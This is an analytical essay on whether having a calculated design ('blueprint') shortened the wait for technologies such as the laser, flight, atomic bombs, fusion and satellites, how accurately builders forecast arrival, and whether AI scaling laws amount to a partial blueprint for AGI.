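A laser makes excited atoms release their light in step, which gives a narrow, intense beam. Physicists had done the same with microwaves since 1954, using a device called the maser, but most thought light would take too much power and a reflecting chamber as small as a wavelength. Bromberg (1988) recounts in *The Birth of the Laser* that Charles Townes of Columbia University calculated in September 1957 that visible light needed no more excited atoms than microwaves did. He and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories then proposed a long, thin chamber with mirrors at the ends and clear sides, so that only light travelling along its length would build up. Their paper, submitted in August 1958, showed that the power needed was practical in one example, potassium vapour lit by a potassium lamp. The paper passes all three tests for a blueprint.

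Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories built the first laser in May 1960, but with a different material, pink ruby. Schawlow had ruled it out, and another physicist had estimated that ruby put only about 1% of the light it absorbed to use. Maiman distrusted the estimate and found that the true figure was much higher. Meanwhile, at Columbia, the potassium vapour was darkening the glass and attacking the seals. In December 1961 a ruby laser destroyed a tumour in a patient's retina at a New York hospital, according to Invention & Technology.

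Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper gave both an equation for spaceflight and a design for a crewed rocket that would burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen. He assumed that all the heat of burning would become motion, which gave an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres a second, and he preferred a rocket that weighed five times as much full as empty. By his equation, that rocket would reach 5.7 × ln 5, or 9.2 kilometres a second, enough for orbit. With the 4.5 kilometres a second exhaust speed of real engines, it would reach only 7.2, too slow for orbit. But the design worked on his own figures, so it passes the tests.

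Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper, *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, had little effect on rocket builders elsewhere because nobody translated it until much later. The American Robert Goddard repeated much of the work 17 years later. A German V-2 crossed into space on 20 June 1944, according to Astronomy's *Oct. 3, 1942* (2025). NASA's *First Human-Made Object to Enter Space* instead credits an American two-stage rocket of 1949, which would make the wait 46 years rather than 41. Practical use came in 1960, when American spy satellites began returning photographs. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, recalls Lyndon Johnson's view that such satellites alone justified all the money spent on space.

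Clarke proposed communication satellites in 1945, but no rocket could put a satellite in orbit until Sputnik's launch in 1957. By the middle of 1961 American companies were building three kinds of relay satellite, and two of each had worked by 1964, according to NASA. Syncom 2, launched in 1963, 18 years after Clarke's proposal, was the first to circle the Earth once a day, as he had specified. Commercial service began with Early Bird in 1965, 20 years after the proposal. Telstar had already relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962, but from a lower orbit.

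The field-effect transistor is the switch inside nearly every modern chip. A voltage on a metal plate controls the current through the semiconductor beneath it. Julius Lilienfeld, a Polish-American physicist, applied for a patent on the idea in 1925, six years before anyone published an accepted theory of semiconductors. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, finds no evidence that he built one and doubts that he could have with the materials of his day. William Shockley of Bell Laboratories had the same idea in 1939, but his group's devices failed before and after the war. In 1946 his colleague John Bardeen calculated that they failed because electric charges at the semiconductor's surface blocked the plate's electric field, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*.

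While testing this explanation, Bardeen and Walter Brattain accidentally discovered a different kind of transistor in 1947. Bell's Dawon Kahng and John Atalla got the field-effect version working around 1960 by growing a layer of oxide on silicon, which removed most of the trouble at the surface. Bell saw no pressing use for it, and other companies put it on sale in 1964. The wait was 35 years for the field-effect version, or 22 if the goal was only to amplify a signal without a vacuum tube, which the 1947 device did.

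The English mathematician Charles Babbage conceived the Analytical Engine in 1834. It was a mechanical computer that would take its program from punched cards and keep its memory separate from the part that did the arithmetic. The government had already spent £17,500, about the price of 22 steam locomotives, on his earlier and simpler Difference Engine, but he had completed only a working piece of its calculating section. Many popular accounts blame Victorian toolmaking for the failure. Weissberger reports in *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer* that Doron Swade, who led the building of a later Difference Engine design at London's Science Museum, disagrees. The museum finished that machine in 2002 from the original drawings, and it worked.

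Babbage never seriously tried to build the Analytical Engine, and his drawings for it were less complete. But he knew how it would work, had a detailed layout and had a working fragment of a similar machine, so the design comes close to passing the tests. No machine did the general-purpose computing it was meant for until 1945, when an electronic computer ran a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The builders of that computer had reinvented Babbage's principles largely without knowing his work.

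### Eleven cases, with and without a blueprint

The table gives four dates for each technology. The date of the first idea is when someone first proposed the technology or understood the effect behind it.

| Case | First idea | Blueprint | First demonstration | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | 1942 | 1951 | 1952 | 1954 |
| Powered flight | 1799 | 1903 | 1903 | 1909 |
| Laser | 1957 | 1958 | 1960 | 1961 |
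| Atomic bomb | 1933 | 1941 | 1945 | 1945 |
| Communication satellites | 1945 | 1945 | 1963 | 1965 |
| Fusion power | 1939 | 1997, for a gain above 1 only | 2022 | not yet |
| Spaceflight | 1903 | 1903 | 1944 | 1960 |
| General-purpose computer | 1834 | 1834 | 1945 | 1945 |
| Fuel-cell car | 1932 | 2004, for an affordable car | 1966 | not yet |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | none | 1960 | 1964 |
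| Copper-oxide superconductors | 1957 | none | 1987 | 2008 |

Some of these dates need explaining. The atomic bomb's blueprint is the MAUD report, which corrected the Frisch-Peierls estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. The hydrogen bomb's practical use dates from when it entered the American arsenal. NIF counts as a blueprint from 1997, when construction began, because its designers had calculated that their capsules would ignite. The calculation was wrong, but the tests use what people knew at the time. The Department of Energy's plan for fuel-cell cars came 38 years after the Electrovan, so it affects only the wait for practical use.

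Eight technologies had a blueprint before their first demonstration. Their waits from blueprint to demonstration were 1, 1, 2, 4, 18, 25, 41 and 111 years, with a median of 11. The Wrights' wait of a few months is rounded up to a year. The other three took 30, 34 and 35 years from the first idea, with a median of 34.

The median wait for practical use was 13 years from a blueprint and 51 years without one. The eight waits from a blueprint were 3, 3, 4, 6, 20, at least 22, 57 and 111 years, and the three without one were 39, 51 and at least 87 years. The waits of at least 22 and at least 87 years are for fuel-cell cars and fusion, which have not yet reached practical use. The medians will stay the same however much longer these two take, because both waits are already above the median of their group.

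Leaving out any one case doesn't reverse either result. Depending on which case is left out, the median wait for a first demonstration is 4 to 18 years with a blueprint and 32 to 34.5 years without one. For practical use, it is 6 to 20 years with a blueprint and 45 to at least 69 years without one.

### Why these medians flatter blueprints

An idea comes before its blueprint, so the wait from the blueprint is shorter than the wait from the idea, even if the blueprint does nothing to speed up the work. In the extreme example, flight arrived 104 years after Cayley's sketch but less than a year after the Wrights' calculated design.

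Counting every technology's wait from its first idea removes this bias and most of the difference. The eight technologies with a blueprint then have a median wait of 29.5 years to a first demonstration, against 34 for the three without one. The medians for practical use are 38.5 and 51 years. But this method introduces the opposite bias, because a technology that takes a century to arrive leaves more time for someone to write a blueprint than one that arrives quickly. The group with blueprints therefore tends to include the longer waits.

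A fairer method sorts each year of waiting by whether a blueprint existed at the time. Flight contributes 104 years without a blueprint and one with. Dividing the number of arrivals by the years waited in each condition gives an arrival rate for each.

Before their first demonstrations, the eight technologies spent a total of 279 years without a blueprint: 104 for flight, 58 for fusion, 35 for the transistor, 34 for the fuel-cell car, 30 for copper oxides, 9 for the hydrogen bomb, 8 for the atomic bomb and 1 for the laser. The eight waits with a blueprint, listed earlier, add up to 203 years.

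| Waiting for | Condition | Years waited | Arrivals | Arrivals per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | no blueprint yet | 279 | 3 | 1.1 |
| First demonstration | blueprint | 203 | 8 | 3.9 |
| Practical use | no blueprint yet | 371 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Practical use | blueprint | 226 | 7 | 3.1 |

In any given year, a technology with a blueprint was about 3.7 times as likely as one without to reach a first demonstration, and nearly six times as likely to reach practical use. Leaving out one case at a time gives a range of 2.0 (without flight) to 7.1 (without the computer) for the first figure, and 3.6 to 10 for the second.

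With only eleven cases, some of this could be luck. If a blueprint made no difference, each arrival would have a 42% chance of falling in a year with a blueprint, since 203 of the 482 years had one. The chance of eight or more of the eleven falling in such years would then be about 4%. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the eleven were a random sample of technologies, but they aren't.

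The calculation also can't separate the effect of a blueprint from the effects of everything else that came with it. For most of the nineteenth century, flight lacked a light enough engine. Counting the wait for flight only from Daimler's engine of 1885 removes 86 years and reduces the ratio from 3.7 to 2.5. The Wrights could write their blueprint only after they had solved balance and measured lift, so having one was partly a sign that they were close to flying.

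### Hindsight and missing failures

The result depends more on which designs count as blueprints than on whether any single case is dropped. A critic could demote Tsiolkovsky's and Babbage's designs to partial blueprints, because Tsiolkovsky had no engine and Babbage had no finished drawings. That leaves six arrivals in 51 years with a blueprint and five in 431 without, and the ratio of arrival rates rises to ten. A more generous judge could count three designs that the table leaves out. Cayley had the right layout for an aeroplane in 1799, Lilienfeld's patent describes something like a modern transistor, and physicists at the 1946 Los Alamos meeting thought Teller's hydrogen bomb would probably work. Counting them gives nine arrivals in 346 years with a blueprint and two in 135 without, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

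Hindsight influences these choices about what counts as a blueprint. Lilienfeld's patent looks like a blueprint because the device now exists, but he had no theory predicting that it would work and didn't know that surface charges would stop it. Teller's concept looks like a mistake because it failed. Clarke's design passes the tests easily now, but CBS News points out that he expected a space station whose crew would replace worn-out vacuum tubes. He was writing before the transistor, and the design he described would have been much harder to build than what engineers eventually built.

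We can't tell from these cases whether a partial blueprint predicted a shorter wait. Nearly every technology in the table had one from the start, so there are hardly any years of waiting without one for comparison.

The list also consists of technologies that people remember, mostly because they worked. The one well-documented failure here is atomically precise manufacturing, which still has no working machine although Drexler published calculations for it in 1992. Adding its 34 years to the total wait with a blueprint reduces the ratio for first demonstrations from 3.7 to 3.1. Removing the difference entirely would take about 540 years of fruitless waiting with a blueprint, or 16 such failures. There may well have been 16, but people have also searched without a blueprint and found nothing, and counting their years would raise the ratio again.

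### What else did the quick cases have?

The eight waits after a blueprint ranged from 1 to 111 years, so something besides the blueprint must explain the difference. The aeroplane, the two bombs and the laser took four years or less, while satellites, fusion, spaceflight and the computer took at least 18.

Money may explain some of the difference, since the two bombs had almost unlimited funding, and leaving them out reduces the ratio to 2.6. But the Wrights paid for their own work, and the best-funded team didn't build the first laser. The military contractor TRG asked the Pentagon for $300,000 to build a laser and received $999,000, yet Maiman built one first with company funds and one assistant. TRG had also hired Gordon Gould, who had written down his own laser design in 1957, but he couldn't get the security clearance to work on the project, according to AIP's *Masers and Lasers, 1951-1960*.

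A project's cost depends on the size of the smallest version that would work. Maiman's ruby rod was about a centimetre across, and the Wrights' aeroplane had to lift only one man. A communication satellite needs a rocket that can reach orbit, and an atomic bomb needs an industry to make a few kilograms of metal. Fusion needs a large machine because a small tokamak loses heat too quickly to come near a gain of 1. The waits fit this pattern quite well. The two projects that fitted in a laboratory or workshop took a year or two from their blueprints, while those that needed a large new machine or industry took between 4 and 111 years. The hydrogen bomb fits the pattern only because the industry for the atomic bomb was already running.

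The cost and speed of trials also mattered, but mainly when people knew what to change. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of lecture slides, argues that technologies advance when people can learn by experimenting with them, even if the underlying science is thin, as it was for early vaccines. The copper oxides support this, since samples were quick to make and the record temperature rose fast without an accepted theory. Shockley's group could also test its devices cheaply, but it made no progress until Bardeen worked out why they were failing. Hydrogen bomb trials were very expensive, but the first full test of a workable concept succeeded, so fast trials were hardly needed.

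### Several routes to one goal

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that sceptics tend to pick one route to a technology, find a flaw in it and declare the goal out of reach. But a goal fails only if every route to it fails. Someone in 1900 could have been right that no machine would fly like a bird, but wrong to conclude that machines would never fly. If five independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

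The laser is the clearest example of this. Five different lasers were running by the end of 1960, and Bromberg traces at least seven approaches to that period, some of which succeeded later. None of the first five used potassium vapour, the example in the blueprint. The Manhattan Project also followed several approaches, using three uranium processes as well as plutonium reactors.

The arithmetic assumes that the routes are independent. Lilienfeld, Shockley and others tried several materials for a field-effect transistor, and charges at the surface made all of them fail. When every route faces the same obstacle, adding routes barely raises the chance of success. Gwern accepts this and gives the example of a proposed method of selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory. The method requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and he thinks there is probably only one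 effective way to do that. He expects steadier progress in writing a genome from scratch, because chemists have many ways to join DNA.

The published laser design attracted the people who tried parallel routes, so those routes don't really compete with the blueprint as an explanation for the laser's short wait. Bromberg says that others had already had individual ideas from the paper, but that the paper combined them and supported them with calculation. After it appeared, IBM turned a research group towards lasers and a young engineer at United Aircraft took up the subject. Babbage's and Tsiolkovsky's designs attracted almost nobody who could build them. A blueprint can't shorten a wait if few people read it, and these two designs account for 152 of the 203 years of waiting with a blueprint.

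Experts disagreed about what to build even when they had a good, widely read blueprint. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological change, found such disagreement in nearly every major advance he examined, though the experts generally agreed on the outline of the problem. Few laser researchers expected the winning design to work, and the physicists at Los Alamos gave widely different estimates of how powerful the first bomb would be. His examples lean towards sudden advances with a clear measure of progress, and he gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.

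### Something that already works

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, proposed a different test in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They wanted to know when research spending is likely to solve a social problem quickly, and they compared vaccines with the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules:

1. The technology must itself contain most of what connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine protects people even in a badly run health system, while a reading method depends on the teacher.
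2. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Most of the eleven cases satisfy the second rule, since it is easy to tell whether a machine flew or a bomb exploded. The first rule helps explain the case of the fuel-cell car, which needs filling stations that its makers don't control.

The third rule, that a working device matters more than a theory, is the most useful here. Sarewitz and Nelson note that the first vaccine came from trial and folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and that researchers have been improving it ever since. The three shortest waits after a blueprint all began with something that already worked. The Wrights had a glider they could steer, Townes had the maser, and Teller and Ulam had the fission bomb. The atomic bomb had no working device to build on in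 1941 and took a little longer, at enormous cost. Tsiolkovsky had only firework and military rockets, and Clarke had the V-2, which reached less than a sixth of the speed he needed.

By this account, a blueprint is most useful when it describes the next step from a working machine. Fusion fits this poorly, because NIF's predecessors could already compress fuel with lasers, though without igniting it, and ignition still took 25 years from the start of NIF's construction. Like the blueprint tests, the rule is much easier to apply in retrospect, when we can see which device was the core of a later one. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz try to make the rules more precise by turning them into a procedure for screening technologies before anyone chooses among them.

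### Who was waiting to buy it?

Demand explains much of what happens after a technology is first demonstrated, but little about the first demonstration itself. Wellerstein (2013) complained that almost every week someone calls for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, cybersecurity or fusion power. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, explain why the project is a poor model for most of these. The American government designed the bomb, paid for it and was its only customer, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt it. It also ran the effort centrally, to make one specific product that it needed for a limited time.

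New energy technologies have to replace equipment that already works. Their buyers are scattered across many industries and countries, and each compares an early, unreliable version with a rival that has been improved for decades. Mowery and colleagues add that early use leads to improvements, which in turn encourage more use, so they favour public support for the first buyers, along with a price on carbon emissions. Instead of a crash programme, they propose something closer to American farm research, which state and federal governments funded jointly and adapted to local crops and soils. In his reply, *Technology Policy and Global Warming* (2010), Andrew Hargadon argues more broadly that the historical case people choose as a model affects how much they decide to invest, and in what.

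The gaps between first demonstration and practical use fit this argument. The atomic bomb took three weeks and the hydrogen bomb two years, and a government was waiting for each. Communication satellites also took two years, and Congress had set up a company to buy them before Syncom 2 flew. Copper-oxide superconductors, which compete with copper and older magnet materials, took 21 years. Fuel-cell cars, which compete with petrol cars and now battery cars, have not displaced them after 60 years.

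Korzekwa argues more generally that such gaps occur because first versions are almost always bad. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed within three weeks. Progress often speeds up afterwards. The greatest intensity available from artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for the 15 years after the first laser. He treats the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to the pattern of bad first versions. Its builders worked in secret with very scarce material and needed a usable weapon, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

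Babbage's machines lacked a customer as well as a builder. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, experts of the day disagreed about whether anyone needed new mathematical tables, and some thought the existing ones were accurate enough. Two Swedes, Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, read about the Difference Engine and built working versions, finishing a prototype in 1843 and full machines in 1853 and 1859. The machines didn't produce the savings the two men had hoped for, and both died bankrupt.

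## Could the people building these technologies tell how close they were?

Georg and Edvard Scheutz misjudged how profitable their machines would be, and other builders have misjudged how long success would take. Some expected to wait decades for something that was two years away, while others announced dates and missed them. Builders with a full design have mostly expected success too soon, while those without one have guessed both too early and too late. This pattern rests on few cases, and some of the most quoted are doubtful.

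### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even the people building a technology often can't tell that it is close. The essay appeared in October 2017, according to the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Its title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he expects no event to make reacting to AGI acceptable in the same way.

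Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that important inventions often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the inventors, and cites Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Enrico Fermi in 1939. In his view, people who say "fifty years" usually say so because they don't see how to do it, and not seeing how feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. He adds that most people know less than the leading team and judge the difficulty by current tools, which will improve.

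He once tested this on a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One named a score of 80 to 90% on the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, so the forecast still held, but by a smaller margin.

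### What Wright, Fermi and the *New York Times* said

Wilbur Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so fifty years fits another account, in which he doubted that anyone would fly in his lifetime. In every version he was discouraged, and he had just measured a third of the lift he expected.

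According to Leo Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" in early 1939. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky restates this as Fermi being 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible. At the time nobody had shown that fission released spare neutrons, but physicists settled the question within weeks. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942, nearly four years after his remark. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits he has no citation, so the remark deserves no weight.

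On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's machine first fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* published "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The article reasoned that if evolution needed a thousand years to perfect rudimentary wings, or ten thousand to grow them from nothing, then mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a flying machine. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. The writer was mocking the inventors, used no figures for lift or engine power, and used birds to judge how hard flight would be, which Kokotajlo warns against. The article shows how little an outsider could see, but it isn't evidence of what the builders could tell.

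### Aird's reply

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, replied to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had used the same examples in *The Precipice*. Aird largely agrees that we shouldn't bet our lives on experts who call a technology impossible, but he doubts that these cases show this as clearly as Yudkowsky and Ord suggest.

He first questions the sources. Wilbur was recalling a private remark seven years after he made it. Wilbur might have invented it to make the achievement sound better, his memory might have improved it, or he might have been venting frustration rather than making a forecast. Fermi's ten per cent might have been a good estimate, since events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. To know, we would need a fair sample of Fermi's other predictions.

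Aird then discusses Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. According to Ord's own footnote, the remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way, so Rutherford's forecast contributed to its own failure. Rutherford may also have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. On the public's surprise at Hiroshima, Aird points out that governments had kept the work secret in wartime, while AI companies work more openly. Despite the secrecy, British, German and Soviet officials knew of attempts to build such a bomb.

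Aird's strongest objection concerns how the cases were chosen. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same few. Someone looking for experts' mistakes could find four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the four cases are little evidence of how often experts are right. Aird suspects that the repeated use of such murky examples is weak evidence that clearer ones are scarce, though he hadn't searched for any. He concludes that the cases should change the minds only of people who started out thinking experts were almost certainly right.

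Some of Aird's readers disagreed. One argued that a forecast that defeats itself makes the future harder to predict, which supports Ord and Yudkowsky. Another said that an expert who calls a 10% chance "remote" misleads people as badly as one who gets the number wrong. Four years before his reactor ran, Fermi still lacked most of the information he needed. A third reader thought that critics could find an excuse for almost any bad forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo said that if there have been only about a hundred important technologies, and flight and the bomb both took nearly everyone by surprise, the chance of another such surprise is at least 2%. Aird called this a good point.

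Aird is right that the examples can't show how often builders are wrong, and his doubts about Wilbur's exact number seem justified. His defence of Fermi is weaker, because even a well-calibrated 10% would have been no use as a warning. Neither man had a blueprint when he made his estimate. Yudkowsky himself accepts that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi "saw how to do it". The Wrights had a calculated design by early 1903 and began building it. So Fermi and the Wrights knew they were close once they had a design, which gave them a few months to a year of warning.

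### Fusion dates that kept moving

Fusion forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that "a method will be found" within two decades for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported this as useful electric power by 1975 and said Bhabha thought his estimate conservative. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters at the same conference that the problem was "unprecedented in difficulty" and wouldn't name a date, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*.

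Three years later, at the second Geneva conference, Bhabha repeated his forecast, this time specifying electricity. Edward Teller correctly guessed that success would not come "before the end of the 20th century" (quoted in Time's *Monster Conference*, 1958).

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) fits curves to forecasts of when fusion power would arrive, drawn from 45 publications, most of them by scientists. It concludes that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is technically wrong. Adding its figures for the years remaining to the years the forecasts were made gives the implied dates for a first plant supplying a grid.

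| Forecasts made around | Years to go | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The expected date slipped by about 28 years in two decades and then stopped moving. That is an improvement, but less than the accelerating progress that Takeda and colleagues describe. The evidence is also rough. Their curve explains only about a third of the variation in the forecasts, and the slope of a straight line fitted to them is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About a dozen of the 45 entries just repeat the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Nearly all of those concern commercial plants, for which the estimate peaked at 53 years in 2001, so they affect the figures in the table less.

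Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws a different rule from 60 years in the field. He recalls that the reactor was said to be 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. In 2001, half a century after the American programme began, the estimates for commercial plants fit this rule well, but the forecasts of a first plant were always shorter.

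Experts still disagree about how close commercial fusion is. Takeda, a co-founder of a fusion company, told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that the largest remaining obstacle was making all the parts of a plant work together. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) rejects the idea that recent breakthroughs could bring commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years.

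### Cars without petrol, and cars without drivers

Carmakers set much shorter deadlines. When DaimlerChrysler showed its NECAR 4 fuel-cell car in March 1999, it said it would have such cars on the market by 2004. GM aimed to have a competitive fuel-cell system ready by 2010 but has never sold a fuel-cell car to the public. Toyota's Mirai, the first fuel-cell car on general sale, came out in 2014. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists commercial hydrogen cars among the technologies that experts wrongly called imminent.

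They have a fuller record for driverless cars, with 31 forecasts from 1940 to 2023. They mark 27 as overoptimistic and leave four undecided. The five overoptimistic forecasts made before 1975 put driverless cars 15 or 20 years away. The 22 made from 2012 onwards typically put them three years away, even though many came from people running the companies involved.

The list of 31 forecasts exaggerates how many people were wrong, because eight came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. It also includes no pessimistic forecasts, although Allyn-Feuer himself wrote in 2016 that the carmakers' date of 2021 was too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that some forecasts may count as correct if a pilot taxi service is enough. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, within the range of 2017 to 2020 that one of its directors gave in 2014.

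By late 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some places. Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or some 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). It is less clear that the service is cheaper than one with drivers. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

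Some insiders also gave up too soon. Uber stopped developing self-driving cars in 2020, and Lyft did the same in 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took such departures, along with Waymo's valuation of only $30 billion, as signs that investors doubted the technology would work soon. Three years later, Waymo's valuation had quadrupled.

### Does a blueprint make forecasters too early?

Forecasters with a blueprint can add up the time each listed task should take, but the total omits any task missing from the list, which would make their forecasts too early. Forecasters without a blueprint have no such list and could err either way. To test this, the table lists forecasts from the cases in this report. It excludes the 1976 fusion plan because Congress never funded it.

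| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a blueprint** | | | |
| Atomic bomb, MAUD committee, 1941 | 2 to 3 years | 4 years | too early |
| Satellites, Clarke, 1945 | about 50 years | 18 years | too late |
| NIF ignition, target as of 2004 | about 2010 | 2022 | too early |
| Fuel cells at $30 per kilowatt, US target | 2015 | $52 in 2020 | too early |
| ITER's first plasma, schedule as of 2022 | 2025 | research to start in 2034 | too early |
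| **Without a full blueprint** | | | |
| Flight, Wilbur Wright, 1901 | 50 years | 2 years | too late |
| New York to Paris by air, Wilbur Wright, 1909 | never | 18 years | too late |
| Chain reaction, Fermi, 1939 | 10% chance | under 4 years | too pessimistic |
| Superconductors above 25 K, Cohen and Anderson, 1972 | never | 14 years | too late |
| Fusion electricity, Bhabha, 1958 | 1975 | not yet | too early |
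| Driverless cars, typical forecast since 2012 | 3 years | limited service from 2020 | too early |

In a February 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, Clarke placed his satellites "perhaps half a century ahead". He is the exception among the five forecasters with a blueprint. His main missing part was a rocket that other people would have to build, so he could only guess when it would be ready.

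The table fits the pattern, but five cases can't establish it. If forecasters with a blueprint were equally likely to be early or late, at least four of the five would still be early about one time in five. Two of the four early forecasts were for fusion machines, so they aren't independent. A technology that hasn't arrived can only show that a forecast was too early. If we count only the goals that people have reached, three cases remain (the bomb, NIF and Clarke), with two early forecasts and one late.

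The explanation fits even fewer cases than the pattern does. It does fit NIF, which was delayed by a problem missing from the list, the mixing of the shell into the fuel. But the cost of fuel cells was on the Department of Energy's list from the start, and engineers reduced it more slowly than planned.

Another possible explanation is that people with a blueprint are usually asking someone to pay for it, and predicting an early date helps them. Wilbur had no such incentive when talking to his brother. Musk and the carmakers had much less than a full blueprint, but they were talking to customers and investors, and the dates they predicted were also too early.

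The size of the errors may be more informative than their direction. The MAUD committee, NIF's planners and Clarke were each wrong by a factor of about three or less. Wilbur Wright, if he really said fifty years, was wrong by a factor of 25.

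## Does AI development have a blueprint?

As of late 2026, AI developers have a partial blueprint for AGI. They know a method that keeps producing more capable systems, and they can calculate one property of a larger system before they build it. But they can't calculate what that system will be able to do, and they don't agree on how much ability would count as AGI. How far to trust their estimates of when AGI will arrive depends partly on how complete the blueprint is, because builders with a design seem to have estimated arrival times more accurately than builders without one.

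### What a scaling law predicts

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word slightly more likely. Developers measure the error by taking the probability that the model gave to each correct word and averaging the negative logarithms. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

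In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained many models of different sizes and found that the error followed a power law:

error = constant × (computing power)^−0.05

Computing power here means the total number of calculations in training. Using ten times as much multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. The returns are small but very regular, and some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range.

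DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a more detailed formula in 2022. It has a fixed part for the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. With unlimited parameters and text, that probability would rise only to about 18%. Other researchers have since refitted the constants and got somewhat different values, but the formula leaves little room between a good model and a perfect predictor, so large differences in ability must correspond to small differences in prediction.

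Scaling laws let developers test an idea on small models and extrapolate to large ones, much as the Wrights tested steel model wings before building a glider. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

### The case that developers have a plan

On the most favourable reading, AI developers are in the position Arthur C. Clarke was in with his satellites. They know what to build and mainly lack computing power, which they can measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. If one developer's training runs grew at that rate, its models' error would fall by about 4.5% a year according to the 2020 formula, even without better methods.

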